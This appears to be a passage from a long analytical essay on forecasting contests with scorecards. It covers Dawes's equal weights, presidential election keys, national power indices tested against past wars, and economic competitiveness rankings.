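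The flat maximum describes a whole population, so it doesn't contradict the four-rival example, in which B wins if data's weight is above 1/4 and A wins if it is below. Among hundreds of applicants, most pairs come out in the same order under any sensible weights, because one applicant is ahead on most factors or far ahead on one. The few pairs that change places barely affect the correlation, but a forecaster comparing two leaders may be looking at one of those pairs.

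### A formula for the value of a sum

Dawes gives a formula for how well an equally weighted sum predicts. Suppose there are M factors, all standardised so that each has a variance of 1. The covariance of their sum with the standardised result is the sum of the factors' individual correlations with it. The variance of the sum is M, plus the correlations between the factors, which add M(M − 1) times their average. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the sum gives

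correlation = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) ÷ √(M + M(M − 1) × r̄)

where each r is one factor's correlation with the result and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of factors.

For three factors with a correlation of 0.4 with the result and 0.3 with one another, this is 1.2 ÷ √4.8, or 0.55. A fourth factor can then help or hurt:

| Factors added up | Correlation with the result | Chance of picking the better of two random rivals |
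|---|---|---|
| One good factor | 0.40 | 63% |
| Three good factors | 0.55 | 68% |
| Three good factors and a useless one | 0.50 | 67% |
| Three good factors and one that predicts the opposite | 0.33 | 61% |
| The same four, with the last one's sign corrected | 0.66 | 73% |

The fourth factor in these examples is uncorrelated with the other three. In the fourth row, its correlation with the result is −0.4, but the analyst has wrongly assumed that more of it is better. This mistake makes the four-factor sum worse than a single good factor. Useless factors do less harm, but the harm accumulates. With five of them, the sum's correlation with the result is 0.38, which is also worse than one good factor alone. Composite indices with dozens of indicators risk the same problem.

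The benefits of valid factors also add up. Ten factors as good as the first three would reach 0.66. So a long list helps if the analyst has evidence for every factor on it, and hurts otherwise.

### Do contests meet the conditions?

The formula and the experiments suggest that equal weights work well when

- each factor predicts the result,
- the analyst knows the direction of each effect,
- the factors are positively correlated, or at least not strongly opposed,
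- the measurements are on a standardised scale, and
- many comparable cases exist on which someone has checked all this.

Graduate admissions meet all five reasonably well. Contests between a few leading rivals often don't.

One reason is that the leaders are a selected group. Height helps in basketball, but it is much less useful for judging which of two professionals is better, because nearly all professionals are tall. The same may be true of compute, talent and data among the companies that already lead in AI. A factor can correlate strongly with success across all companies but only weakly among the four leaders.

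The direction of a factor's effect is also less obvious than it is for exam scores. Heavy government support for AI companies could mean that a country is ahead, or that its government is worried about being behind. An analyst could check the direction against past contests, but most fields have too few. If a factor's true correlation with the result is 0.4, its measured correlation in 20 contests could easily be anywhere from about zero to 0.7.

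The flat maximum depends on the factors not being negatively correlated. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.93. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, the sums have a correlation of only 0.50. At −0.8 the sums are uncorrelated, so the result depends almost entirely on the choice of weights. Close contests tend to have negatively correlated factors, because once an analyst has dropped every rival that another matches or beats on every factor, each remaining rival leads each of the others on at least one factor. In the four-rival table, the correlation between compute and data is −0.58.

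Dawes's example of equal weighting in public life has the same feature. In the 1970s, officials in Denver couldn't agree on how to weigh a police bullet's stopping power against the harm it might do, and two researchers got them to accept equal weights. Dawes notes in a footnote that only eight bullets were not beaten by some other bullet on both counts, so any weights would have chosen one of the eight. (The weights here expressed preferences, so the case is no evidence that equal weights predict well.)

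Standardising is also harder with few rivals. An admissions office can calculate averages and standard deviations from hundreds of applicants. If an analyst standardises the table using only its four rivals, B leads A by 1.92 to 1.56, so Dawes's method gives the same winner as the rank sum. But if D had 80 units of data instead of 102, A would lead by 2.79 to 1.38. The result depends on the weakest rival, as it does with min-max scaling. An analyst could avoid this by standardising against a large, fixed group of developers.

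The most serious problem is the shortage of comparable cases. By Dawes's rule of thumb, estimating weights for three factors would take 45 to 60 finished contests. Equal weights need fewer, but someone still has to check that the factors predict the outcome. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a psychiatrist, who can draw on data from thousands of patients, with an intelligence analyst asked about the Syrian civil war, which happened only once. There are fewer civil wars than patients with the same illness, and the wars differ more from one another. Researchers have tested added-up measures of national power on interstate wars, but those wars also vary a lot.

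Mellers and colleagues were part of the Good Judgment Project, which won a US intelligence forecasting tournament in each of its four years, from 2011 to 2015. They had no statistical models for most of the questions. They collected probabilities from volunteers and combined them with formulas that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. So arithmetic did help with geopolitics, but it combined estimates of the same probability, not scores on different factors. Software can now supply such estimates too. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots finished in a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026.

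### Elections

American presidential elections come closer to meeting the conditions than most big contests. They happen every four years under similar rules, usually have two serious candidates, and produce a clear result.

J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, promoted the index method for problems with many factors and few cases. The analyst lists every factor that research shows helps or hurts a candidate, scores each candidate 0 or 1 on each factor, and adds up the scores. If past results are available, a simple regression of vote share on the index converts the total into a predicted vote share. The regression estimates only two numbers however long the list is, so there is little room for overfitting at that stage.

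In *Predicting Elections from Biographical Information about Candidates* (2011), Armstrong and Andreas Graefe scored candidates on 59 facts about their lives, such as height, education and family background. The candidate with the higher score won the popular vote in 27 of the 29 US presidential elections from 1896 to 2008. They sensibly left out the election being forecast when estimating the regression. But they compiled the list of 59 facts when all the results were known, and leaving out one election at a time doesn't correct for that.

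Graefe's *Improving Forecasts Using Equally Weighted Predictors* (2015) is a better test of the weights themselves. It replaced the weights in nine published regression models of presidential elections with equal ones. Over the ten elections from 1976 to 2012, equal weights had a smaller average error in six of the nine models, and the error was 5% lower overall. The sum of all 27 variables used across the nine models did better still, missing the vote share by 1.3 percentage points on average, 48% less than the typical model. The validity formula predicts this for a long list of factors with known signs, but political scientists had already refined these factors over several decades.

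The best-known election scorecard is the Keys to the White House, which the historian Allan Lichtman and the geophysicist Vladimir Keilis-Borok devised in 1981. It has 13 true-or-false statements about the party in power, for instance that the economy is not in recession and that there is no sustained social unrest. If six or more are false, that party is forecast to lose. The keys have equal weights. Each is judged against a fixed standard, so unlike a rank, it doesn't change when another candidate joins the race, except for the key about third parties.

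Lichtman and Keilis-Borok developed the keys from the 31 elections between 1860 and 1980, or about 2.4 elections per key, so the good fit to those years means little. The forecasts since then are a real out-of-sample test. Lichtman's calls matched both the popular vote and the electoral college, which decides the presidency, in eight of the 11 elections from 1984 to 2024. These are the other three:

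| Election | Lichtman's call | Popular vote | Electoral college |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Gore | Gore | Bush |
| 2016 | Trump | Clinton | Trump |
| 2024 | Harris | Trump | Trump |

Lichtman counts ten successes out of 11, including 2000, because the keys then predicted the popular vote, and 2016, because they had since come to predict the winner of the presidency. In 2024, the journalists Lars Emerson and Michael Lovito of The Postrider challenged this account, pointing out that Lichtman was still writing in 2016 that the keys predicted the popular vote. Applying either standard to every election gives nine out of 11. That is still good, but the leader in the final national polls also won the popular vote in nine of those elections. Lichtman usually made the call months before those polls, which counts in the keys' favour.

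The 2024 miss also showed how much judgement goes into the scoring. In September, Lichtman counted eight keys for Harris and three against, and left two open, so his system predicted a Harris win whichever way those two went. The election forecaster Nate Silver counted at least seven of the same 13 keys against her. Some keys depend on whether a candidate is charismatic or whether the government has made a major change in policy, and people who prefer different candidates can honestly disagree about that. Burgess's parole factors, such as age, left less room for disagreement.

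Lichtman's keys don't give probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. A party with five false keys gets the same prediction as a party with none. If Lichtman had given a party with five false keys, for example, a 60% chance of winning, the miss in 2024 would have counted for much less against the method.

### Broken legs

Meehl knew that formulas leave things out. In his best-known example, an actuarial table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday the professor has a broken leg, which the table doesn't include. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly cut the probability to almost zero.

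A contest can also have a "broken leg", a major event that the total doesn't reflect. For example, a developer might lose access to chips overnight because of an export ban, or most of its senior researchers might resign. It would be silly to stick to the total after that.

Experts see too many broken legs, or exceptional facts that seem to justify overruling a formula. Yu and Kuncel note that such cues are rare by definition, so an expert has more chances to make an error than to use a real insight, and a vivid story makes people neglect ordinary information. Kuncel and colleagues cite research showing that experts typically add little or nothing to a formula based on the same factors. Meehl suggested that experts who want to overrule a formula write down each exception in advance, so that someone can later check whether the exceptions improved the forecasts. After the 2024 election, it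 was easy to call Joe Biden's withdrawal in July the broken leg that the keys had missed, but an override would have counted as insight only if someone had recorded it before November.

A good broken-leg cue is nearly decisive on its own, and people with different views about the contest would agree that it is. News that the leader's data centres have no power would qualify, but a claim that the leader has grown complacent would not.

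### Letting one factor decide

A single measure can sometimes predict better than most experts. In one study that Dawes describes, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities would have classified 80% correctly, and only nine of the officers did better than that. Dawes reported this after the results were known, so hindsight may have influenced the choice of that ratio.

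The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein turned the idea into a rule in 1996 and called it take-the-best. To compare two rivals, the forecaster

1. orders the factors by how often each has pointed to the right answer in past comparisons,
2. looks at the first factor, and picks the rival it favours, and
3. goes on to the next factor only if the rivals are level on that one.

Take-the-best is not a compensatory method, because factors further down the list cannot make up for a loss at the top. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested it in 1999 on 20 data sets, on topics such as school dropout rates and city populations. On new cases, take-the-best chose correctly 71% of the time, compared with 69% for equal weights and 68% for regression. It used an average of 2.4 factors per decision, while the others used 7.7. Regression was the most accurate of the three on the data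 used to build the rules, at 77%, but its accuracy fell the most on new cases.

The three methods perform similarly enough that the choice between them seems to matter less than having past cases. In the four-rival contest, take-the-best picks A if it checks compute or talent first and B if it checks data first. The forecaster has to set that order by counting how often the rival with more compute, or more data, won earlier contests.

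## Did national power indices predict who won wars?

A forecaster needs a list of finished contests to order the factors for take-the-best or to test any other rule. No such list exists for AI, but political scientists have recorded the sides and winners of wars fought between states since 1816. They have also scored national power for the same years, so they can count how often the side with the higher score won.

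### Six shares of the world

The most widely used of these scorecards is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced in 1972. It draws on a data set from the Correlates of War project, which collects statistics on wars and states. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* has yearly figures from 1816 to 2022 on six resources:

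- total population
- urban population
- iron and steel production
- energy consumption
- military personnel
- military expenditure

On each resource, a state's score is its share of the world total, and CINC is the average of the six shares. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that a score of 1 would mean that one state accounted for the world total of all six resources. Melvin Small and Singer reported in 1982 that changing the equal weights made no meaningful difference, as the flat maximum would suggest for resources that mostly rise and fall together.

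Dividing by the world total makes each state's score depend on other states' output, the same weakness that caused rank reversals in the Analytic Hierarchy Process. In an index that averages only steel and population shares, a state P with 30% of the world's steel output and 10% of its people leads a state Q with 10% of the steel and 28% of the people, by 20% to 19%. If other countries then double the world's steel output, P's and Q's steel shares halve, and Q leads by 16.5% to 12.5%, even though both make as much steel as before.

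CINC also favours states with many people. Two of its six columns count people, and a third, military personnel, tends to grow with population. A state with 30% of the world's people, 20% of its city-dwellers and 10% of its soldiers would score 10% even if it made no steel, used no energy and spent nothing on its military. That would equal the score of a state with 15% of the world's steel, energy and military spending, but only 3% of its people, 8% of its city-dwellers and 4% of its soldiers.

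The Opium Wars were close to a real version of this comparison. Britain fought China from 1839 to 1842 and again, allied with France, from 1856 to 1860. China had more than ten times as many people as Britain, and their CINC scores were about equal. China lost both wars. It gave up Hong Kong Island in the first, and British and French troops entered Beijing in the second.

In their 1972 chapter, Singer and colleagues studied whether major wars are more common when power is concentrated in a few states or spread among many; they didn't design CINC to pick winners. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, accepts aggregate measures as a baseline for that kind of theory, although they have had only mixed success against the historical record. Kitchen calls it a "category mistake" to use them to measure what a state can make others do. Military strength, money and diplomatic skill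 don't convert easily into one another and have no common unit, so Kitchen regards the weights in these measures as essentially arbitrary.

Arbitrary weights are a good reason to doubt an index, but such an index can still predict well, as Dawes's random weights did. To find out whether CINC predicts who wins wars, we have to compare its scores with the outcomes of past wars.

### GDP, CINC and wealth per person

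In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, tested CINC against gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, and against GDP multiplied by GDP per person. Beckley argued that a large population uses up resources as well as producing them, since a state has to feed, police and defend its people before it can spend anything on beating a rival. A measure of power should therefore subtract what the population uses, and GDP per person is a rough guide to how much is left over.

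The product can also be written as

GDP × (GDP ÷ population) = GDP² ÷ population

so if two countries have the same GDP, the one with fewer people scores higher. In CINC, more people always means a higher score.

Beckley counted how often the side that was ahead on each measure won:

| Measure | 54 bilateral wars | 276 disputes |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% | 64% |
| CINC | 70% | 64% |
| GDP × GDP per person | 78% | 70% |

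All three did better than guessing. Coin flips would get 70% or more of 54 wars right only about twice in a thousand tries. On disputes, CINC and GDP did about as well as the hiring formulas that Kuncel and colleagues reviewed, which would pick the better of two candidates about 64% of the time.

The evidence that Beckley's product is better than CINC is much weaker. The difference between 70% and 78% of 54 wars is about four wars. Even if the two measures disagreed only on those four, one of them would be right on all four by chance one time in eight. The disputes are better evidence, because six percentage points of 276 is about 17 disputes. That difference is hard to attribute to luck unless the measures disagreed on more than about 75 disputes. But many disputes involve the same few countries, so the 276 cases are not fully independent.

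Beckley's product is also sensitive to errors in GDP, because it squares them. Kitchen gives the example of Nigeria, whose GDP figure jumped by 89% overnight in 2014 when the country revised the basis of its statistics. Nobody thought Nigeria had become nearly twice as powerful, but any index proportional to GDP would have risen by the same 89%, and Beckley's product would have risen about 3.6-fold.

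According to the textbook chapter, the common measures of power all correlate strongly with one another, which may explain why GDP and CINC have such similar records. They presumably give the same prediction for most wars, so only the few wars on which they differ can show which is better.

### Only some quarrels become wars

When one country is obviously much stronger than another, the weaker one often gives way without fighting, so their dispute never appears in a list of wars. Such a list therefore has a larger share of contests that looked close beforehand than disputes in general do, and those are the hardest to predict.

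Suppose that 100 pairs of countries quarrel. In 60 pairs, one side is far stronger and would win a war 95% of the time. In the other 40, the stronger side has only a slight edge and would win 60% of the time. If all 100 pairs fought, the stronger side would win 81 of the wars. If only 10 of the lopsided pairs and 30 of the close pairs fought, the stronger side would win about 69% of the wars, which is close to the success rate of GDP and CINC in Beckley's test.

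There is some evidence for this kind of selection. The textbook chapter compares CINC scores with military confrontations between pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014. It finds that pairs with a bigger gap in power were less likely to clash, and that a stronger state was more likely than a weaker one to start a confrontation. The chapter treats these results as contradictory, but both can be true if unequal pairs seldom fight and the stronger side usually starts the fights. The effects are small. The chapter estimates that a tenfold lead in CINC raises the odds of starting a confrontation by only about a fifth.

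Selection can also make an index look better than it is. A government may attack because it expects to win easily, which adds lopsided wars to the list. Beckley's main test covers only wars between two states, so it excludes the two world wars. The coalition with the larger combined economy won both, so including them might make resources appear more important.

A forecaster predicting who will win a war that has just begun should use the record of wars that were fought, without correcting for selection. But the stronger of two rivals may have more than a 70% chance of getting its way over the next 20 years, mostly without fighting.

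### Counting weapons

GDP and CINC mostly measure what a state could turn into military power if it had time. Souva (2023), in *Material military power*, argues that this is why common measures often give implausible results, and proposes one based mainly on weapons. It covers 1865 to 2019 and includes the main naval, air and land weapons, along with nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. Souva compared how often different measures picked the winner:

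| Measure | Winners picked correctly |
|---|---|
| Souva's weapons measure | 80% |
| Military spending | 75% |
| Naval tonnage alone, 1865–1945 | 71% |
| GDP × GDP per person | 69% |

Beckley's product scores 69% here and 78% in Beckley's own test. The formula is the same, so the nine-point drop must come from differences in the cases and the data. That drop is larger than the product's eight-point lead over CINC. A forecaster can't tell from either table which measure would do best on the next set of wars. Each author's measure also scored highest in that author's test, so a third test by somebody else would be useful.

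It makes sense that weapons predict better than wealth. If a war starts tomorrow, an army fights it with the equipment it already has. Spending is a less direct measure. Kitchen points out that cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corruption all raise military spending without adding strength, and that this year's budget doesn't count the tanks a country bought ten years ago. Over a longer period, wealth may predict better, because a rich country can buy weapons during a long war or before a distant one.

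Naval tonnage does surprisingly well for a single measure. Countries with large fleets also tended to have shipyards, steel, trained crews and the money to run them, so tonnage probably reflected many other strengths. But its 71% covers a shorter period than the rest of Souva's data, so a close comparison with the 80% is unreliable.

Counting weapons can also mislead because some of them may have no bearing on the contest. Nuclear-armed states have often fought countries without nuclear weapons and not used their own. Kitchen points out that which capabilities matter depends on the conflict, and that combining ships, aircraft, armour and cyber weapons into one number requires assumptions about the kind of war that is coming.

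### The same six columns, combined differently

These results suggest that CINC is a mediocre but useful guide. Carroll and Kenkel (2019) reach a much harsher conclusion in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*. They tested the capability ratio, one side's share of the two sides' combined CINC scores, on the outcomes of militarised disputes (which include threats and shows of force as well as wars) and found it "barely better than random guessing".

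A measure can pick the right side 64% or 70% of the time and still barely beat guessing when a forecaster has to give probabilities for all the possible outcomes. Beckley's figures show how often the side ahead on a measure won. But most militarised disputes end in stalemate, and the forecaster has to predict those too.

Suppose that 70% of disputes end in stalemate and that the side ahead on CINC wins 64% of the others. A forecaster who ignores CINC gives every dispute a 70% chance of stalemate and each side a 15% chance of winning. A forecaster who uses CINC changes the 15% to 19% for the stronger side and 11% for the weaker. If the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all three outcomes, the first forecaster scores 0.465 and the second 0.461, an improvement of less than 1%. If every contest had a winner and the side ahead on CINC still won 64% of the time, using CINC would improve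 the Brier score by 8%, from 0.25 to 0.23.

Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to build a better measure from the same data, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score. Their model uses each of the six resources as a separate predictor, instead of averaging them first, and estimates the probability that one side would win if the two fought. According to the notes to their replication data, they filled gaps in the figures by statistical estimation, trained several machine-learning models and combined the predictions.

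They report that the new score is about ten times better than the capability ratio at predicting how disputes end. This is an impressive gain from the same six columns, but it can still leave most of the uncertainty. If the capability ratio improves on guessing by 1%, for example, the new score improves on guessing by only about 10%.

The result counts against adding up factors, because the data were the same and only the way of combining them changed. An average has to treat an extra 1% of the world's population as equally useful to every state. A flexible model could find that population helps much more if a state also has the industry to arm its soldiers, which is one possible explanation for China's defeat in the Opium Wars.

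Carroll and Kenkel also reran 18 earlier analyses in which other researchers had used the capability ratio to account for differences in power. Replacing the ratio with their own score usually improved the fit, including on cases they had not used for fitting. This is a good sign that the model did not just overfit past results, which is a risk when researchers choose weights after the results are known. But nobody could train such a model on AI contests, because none has finished.

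### Second against twenty-second

Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. A month earlier, Global Firepower, a website that ranks the world's armed forces every year, had placed Russia second and Ukraine 22nd in its 2022 list.

According to Rubryka's *Ukraine moves up in world's most powerful armies ranking* (2022), Global Firepower's list covered 140 countries and combined more than 50 factors, from military strength and finance to logistics and geography. Global Firepower then adjusted the totals with bonuses and penalties. Lower scores are better, with 0.0000 as the ideal. Ukraine scored 0.3266, between Taiwan's 0.3215 and Canada's 0.3601, and ranked three places higher than the year before.

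Many experts also expected Russia to win quickly and decisively. In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, O'Brien says that analysts grossly overestimated Russia's military and dismissed Ukraine's chances of resisting effectively. O'Brien finds their certainty as remarkable as their error.

Russia did not win quickly. By June 2022, Ukraine had repulsed part of the invasion and Russia had limited its operations to the south and east of Ukraine (Beverelli 2022, *On the Irrelevance of Ranking Militaries*).

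Beverelli blames the ranking for leaving out four things:

- political leadership, which sets the goals of a war
- doctrine, meaning how a military plans to use its forces
- tactical skill
- morale

France had one of the most powerful militaries in the world in 1940, but lost because its doctrine didn't suit the war Germany fought. In 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise, with superior numbers and on two fronts at once, and still failed to defeat it. Beverelli adds that NATO countries had trained the Ukrainian forces, who were also defending their homeland.

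These explanations are plausible, but Beverelli chose the examples knowing how they ended. After almost any upset, someone can find a missing factor that explains it. Leadership or morale can help a forecaster only if somebody scores it before the fighting starts and checks the scores against many wars, including those the stronger side won.

*Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* examines one non-material factor, the relationship between a government and its military. Some governments protect themselves against coups in ways that weaken their armies, such as promoting officers for loyalty or splitting the forces into rival units. States that do this, or whose militaries have a large domestic role, appear substantially less likely to win interstate wars, even after allowing for material capabilities and type of government. The evidence is preliminary, but forecasters can observe these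 conditions in peacetime. Wealth also matters, as armies from richer countries regularly did better than those of poorer opponents across several hundred battles fought from 1898 to 1987.

A year into the war, Global Firepower moved Ukraine up from 22nd to 15th, with a score of 0.2516. Mind's *Ukraine improved its position in the ranking of the world's strongest armies* quotes the website's explanation, which cites Ukraine's response to the invasion, Western money and equipment, and the "introduction of new key categories" that helped Ukraine's placing. The new categories are a change in the index's method rather than in Ukraine's situation. Because the website applied all three changes at once, a reader can't tell how many of the seven places came from each.

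Global Firepower also said that the war had exposed limits in Russia's readiness, command, training and supply despite its superiority in manpower and materiel, but it kept Russia in second place. That ranking is hard to justify if those four weaknesses matter as much as the statement suggested. It may well be right if it means only that Russia has more equipment and people than every country except the United States, but then it doesn't help much in predicting how a particular war will go.

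### How wrong was the ranking?

Global Firepower ranked Russia second and Ukraine 22nd, but its list gave no outcome, date or probability for a war between them. People who read the ranking as a forecast of a quick Russian win supplied those themselves. The list was compatible with Russia taking Kyiv in three days, or with Russia holding part of eastern Ukraine after years of fighting.

GDP and Beckley's product would also have predicted a Russian win, because Russia's economy was about nine times the size of Ukraine's in 2021 and Russia was richer per person. The experts expected Russia to win too, so the war in Ukraine is poor evidence for preferring experts to scorecards or the reverse.

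The indices' past record suggests how confident a forecaster should have been. In Beckley's and Souva's tests, the side that was ahead lost between 20% and 32% of the time. A forecaster who used these figures would have given Russia about a 70% to 80% chance of winning. The probability of a quick and decisive victory should have been lower still, because that is only one way to win. When no such victory happened, a 70% forecast of one would have had a Brier score of 0.49, and a 95% forecast would have had a worse score of 0.90.

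For the same reason, a single upset doesn't prove that rankings are worthless. Beverelli concludes that ranking militaries is "nearly impossible, meaningless, and irrelevant", and cites the American defeat in Vietnam as another example. Kitchen uses the same war to make nearly the opposite point. Few people would say that the United States was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s. Kitchen treats power as a probability of prevailing, so the stronger side can lose even if its strength was assessed correctly. Kitchen's view fits the evidence better, since an index that picks 70% or 80% of winners is far from meaningless. But it also lets a defender of any ranking call every miss bad luck, and only a count over many wars can settle whether the misses are too frequent.

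A table of single countries also leaves out much of Ukraine's resources in this war, which included weapons and money from states whose combined economies were many times the size of Russia's. How much of that help would arrive was hard to know in advance, and it depended partly on forecasts of the war.

O'Brien describes how predictions of a Russian victory over Ukraine helped Russia. For years before 2022, some analysts argued against giving Ukraine crucial military aid because they thought Russia would win a conventional war too quickly for the aid to matter. After the invasion, some of Ukraine's most important friends hesitated to send advanced weapons, partly because they believed Ukraine couldn't use them or would fall before it had the chance. Having fewer weapons made Ukraine more likely to lose.

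## Did competitiveness and preparedness rankings predict results?

Wars are rare, but economies grow or shrink every year, so researchers can test rankings of economies far more often than rankings of armies. The two best-known economic rankings came from the World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation that runs the annual meeting in Davos, and IMD, a business school in Lausanne. They published a joint index until 1996 and separate ones after that. According to Lall's *Comparing National Competitive Performance* (2001), governments used high rankings to attract foreign investors, and critics used low ones to berate policymakers.

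### How the two indices worked

The Forum's Global Competitiveness Index replaced an earlier version in 2006. It combined more than 100 indicators, which the Forum sorted into 12 pillars and then into three groups. The weights of the groups depended on a country's stage of development. The theory was that poor countries grow by using cheap labour and natural resources, middle-income countries by investing, and rich countries by innovating. Petrylė (2016), in *Does the Global Competitiveness Index Demonstrate the Resilience of Countries to Economic Crises?*, gives the weights:

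| Group of pillars | Poor | Middle-income | Rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirements (institutions, infrastructure, economic stability, health and primary education) | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Efficiency (higher education, goods, labour and financial markets, technology, market size) | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| Innovation and business sophistication | 5% | 10% | 30% |

Countries between two stages got weights in between. Varying the weights is sensible if a factor matters more in some countries than in others, but it makes the totals hard to compare. Suppose a country scores 6 out of 7 on basic requirements, 4.5 on efficiency and 3.5 on innovation. Its total is 5.35 with the weights for poor countries, 5.00 with the middle set and 4.50 with the weights for rich countries. A country could therefore fall in the ranking because it had become richer, even if none of its scores fell.

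Many of the indicators came from a survey of business executives. Ochel and Röhn report in *Ranking of Countries* that 226 executives answered for Turkey in 2004 but only 20 for Sweden. Executives in different countries may also apply different standards. German executives rated their country 2.2 out of 7 for ease of hiring and firing, which put it 102nd of 104 countries, behind Portugal, Spain, Greece and Turkey. Yet the OECD rated Germany's rules as less restrictive than those of all four. Local partners ran the survey in each country, and the World Economic Forum's *The Global Competitiveness Report 2014–2015* (2014) lists national competitiveness councils among them. These councils have a conflict of interest because their job is to make their countries more competitive.

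IMD's yearbook used the same weights for every country. The 2005 edition had 241 criteria in 20 subfactors, such as prices, fiscal policy and education. Each subfactor counted for 5% of the total, however many criteria it contained, and a statistic counted twice as much as a survey answer. Ochel and Röhn found no theory or statistical test behind IMD's choice of factors. Lall's more basic complaint is that IMD never named an outcome that its scores should correlate with, so nobody could show that the scores were wrong.

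The Forum did name an outcome, but it changed its scoring abruptly in 2000. In 1999, it gave the lowest marks for innovation to countries whose companies got their technology from abroad. In 2000, it gave each country credit for innovating or importing technology, whichever the country did better. Mexico came 45th on innovation that year but 12th on "economic creativity", because it ranked fourth on importing technology. Lall points out that the 2000 report didn't mention the change.

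### Scores and later growth

In *Understanding Global Competitiveness* (Sachs, 2001), the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who co-directed the Forum's report at the time, defined competitiveness as the capacity for sustained growth over the medium term, which in practice meant about five years. Sachs and John McArthur had chosen the factors for the 2001 index by testing them against growth in 75 countries from 1992 to 2000, and they set the weights by regression. Unlike the equal weights in most indices, these weights were predictive coefficients, but they were estimated from growth that had already happened.

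Ochel and Röhn compared the 2001 scores with growth in income per person from 2000 to 2004. The Forum's index had a slight positive correlation with growth, which was not statistically significant, and IMD's had a negative one. The test is rough because the period was short, began before the scores came out and included the aftermath of the dot-com crash. With 75 countries, a correlation of 0.2 in either direction could easily be due to chance.

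A likely reason for the weak results is that the scores mostly reflected how rich a country already was. Lall reports that the Forum's index of "current competitiveness" in 2000 accounted for 83% of the variation in income per person. One question, on how demanding a country's customers were, accounted for 84% by itself, and another, on how strict its environmental rules were, accounted for 82%. Lall argues that customers probably become demanding because they are rich, not the other way round. The Forum's reports often did not separate cause from effect. The 1999 edition, for example, suggested that Chile could raise its income per person by 15% if it increased its patents from 0.6 to 1.2 per million people.

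Income is a poor guide to growth, since a poor country can grow quickly by copying technology that rich countries already use. In the 2001 ranking, Finland came first, and Nicaragua, Nigeria and Zimbabwe ranked last among the 75 countries. Zimbabwe's economy shrank for most of the following decade, but Nigeria's grew much faster than Finland's, helped by high oil prices.

The Forum also compared each country's score with its income, an exercise Lall likened to "selling snake oil". In 2000, the Forum warned that incomes in Singapore, Ireland, Italy and some other countries were higher than their scores justified and might be unsustainable. It described others, including India and South Africa, as performing below their potential. India went on to grow quickly and Italy hardly grew, but Singapore outgrew most rich countries.

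A fairer test is whether the index improves a forecast that already uses past growth. Economists call this a Granger causality test. In its simplest form, they estimate

growth this year = a + b × growth last year + c × index last year

and check whether c differs from zero. Kordalska and Olczyk (2016), in *Global Competitiveness and Economic Growth*, ran a version of this test on 114 countries from 2006 to 2014, and also ran it in reverse, with growth predicting the index. The reverse relationship was the stronger one, so a country that grew quickly could expect a better score later. The index did help to predict growth in most low-income countries and in the rich members of the OECD. Among middle-income countries, it helped only for large economies such as China and India. Nine years is a short period for this method, whose inventors considered it reliable with about 31.

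*Beyond Competitiveness* (Antonakakis, Fisera and Tiruneh, 2025) found a more favourable result in 62 countries from 2007 to 2019. Countries with higher scores tended to grow faster over the next five years. But productivity predicted growth better than the index did, so a forecaster would do better with a single productivity figure than with the Forum's total of more than 100 indicators. The index may still add something to a forecast that starts from productivity.

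### The rankings before the 2008 crisis

The financial crisis of 2008 tested the rankings more severely than an ordinary year. Ochel and Röhn list the places of the 30 OECD members in the last rankings they had, from 2005. These are six of them, with what happened next:

| Country | IMD | Forum | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | 2nd | Its housing and banking crisis spread around the world |
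| Iceland | 2nd | 5th | Its three biggest banks failed within days of one another in October 2008 |
| Australia | 7th | 8th | Its economy grew in 2009 |
| Ireland | 9th | 19th | It needed rescue loans in 2010 |
| Greece | 27th | 26th | It needed rescue loans in 2010 and went into a long depression |
| Poland | 30th | 28th | It was the only EU member whose economy grew in 2009 |

The rankings fit Australia and Greece but not Iceland or Poland. Iceland's banks had grown to many times the size of its economy. Good schools and low corruption could offset that weakness in a weighted sum, but they could not make up for it when the banks failed. Kordalska and Olczyk also note that the United States rose from sixth to first in the Forum's index between 2007 and 2008, although neither its institutions nor its infrastructure could have changed that much in a year.

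Six countries chosen for their contrasts don't show how well the index predicted growth overall. Petrylė compared the Forum's 2006 scores with later growth in 32 countries, mostly European. The scores had little or no relationship with average growth from 2008 to 2012 or from 2006 to 2015. Among single crisis years, the relationship was clearest in 2008, when countries with higher scores tended to grow more slowly.

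But Petrylė also found that countries with higher scores had steadier growth between 2006 and 2015, and concluded that the index does show resilience. The comparison doesn't control for income. Rich countries usually have steadier growth, and the Forum's scores follow income closely, so income per person might have shown the same pattern.

### Krugman's objection

In a 1994 essay, the economist Paul Krugman raised a deeper objection to these rankings, calling competitiveness "a meaningless word when applied to national economies". He argued that a country doesn't go out of business when it can't compete, as a company does, and that trade between countries usually benefits both sides. If the United States imports television sets instead of making them, its workers can move to jobs that pay better, and the countries that make the sets gain too. On this view, people who talk about national competitiveness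 are really talking about productivity, which raises living standards whatever other countries do. Productivity predicted growth better than the Forum's index did, which fits Krugman's view.

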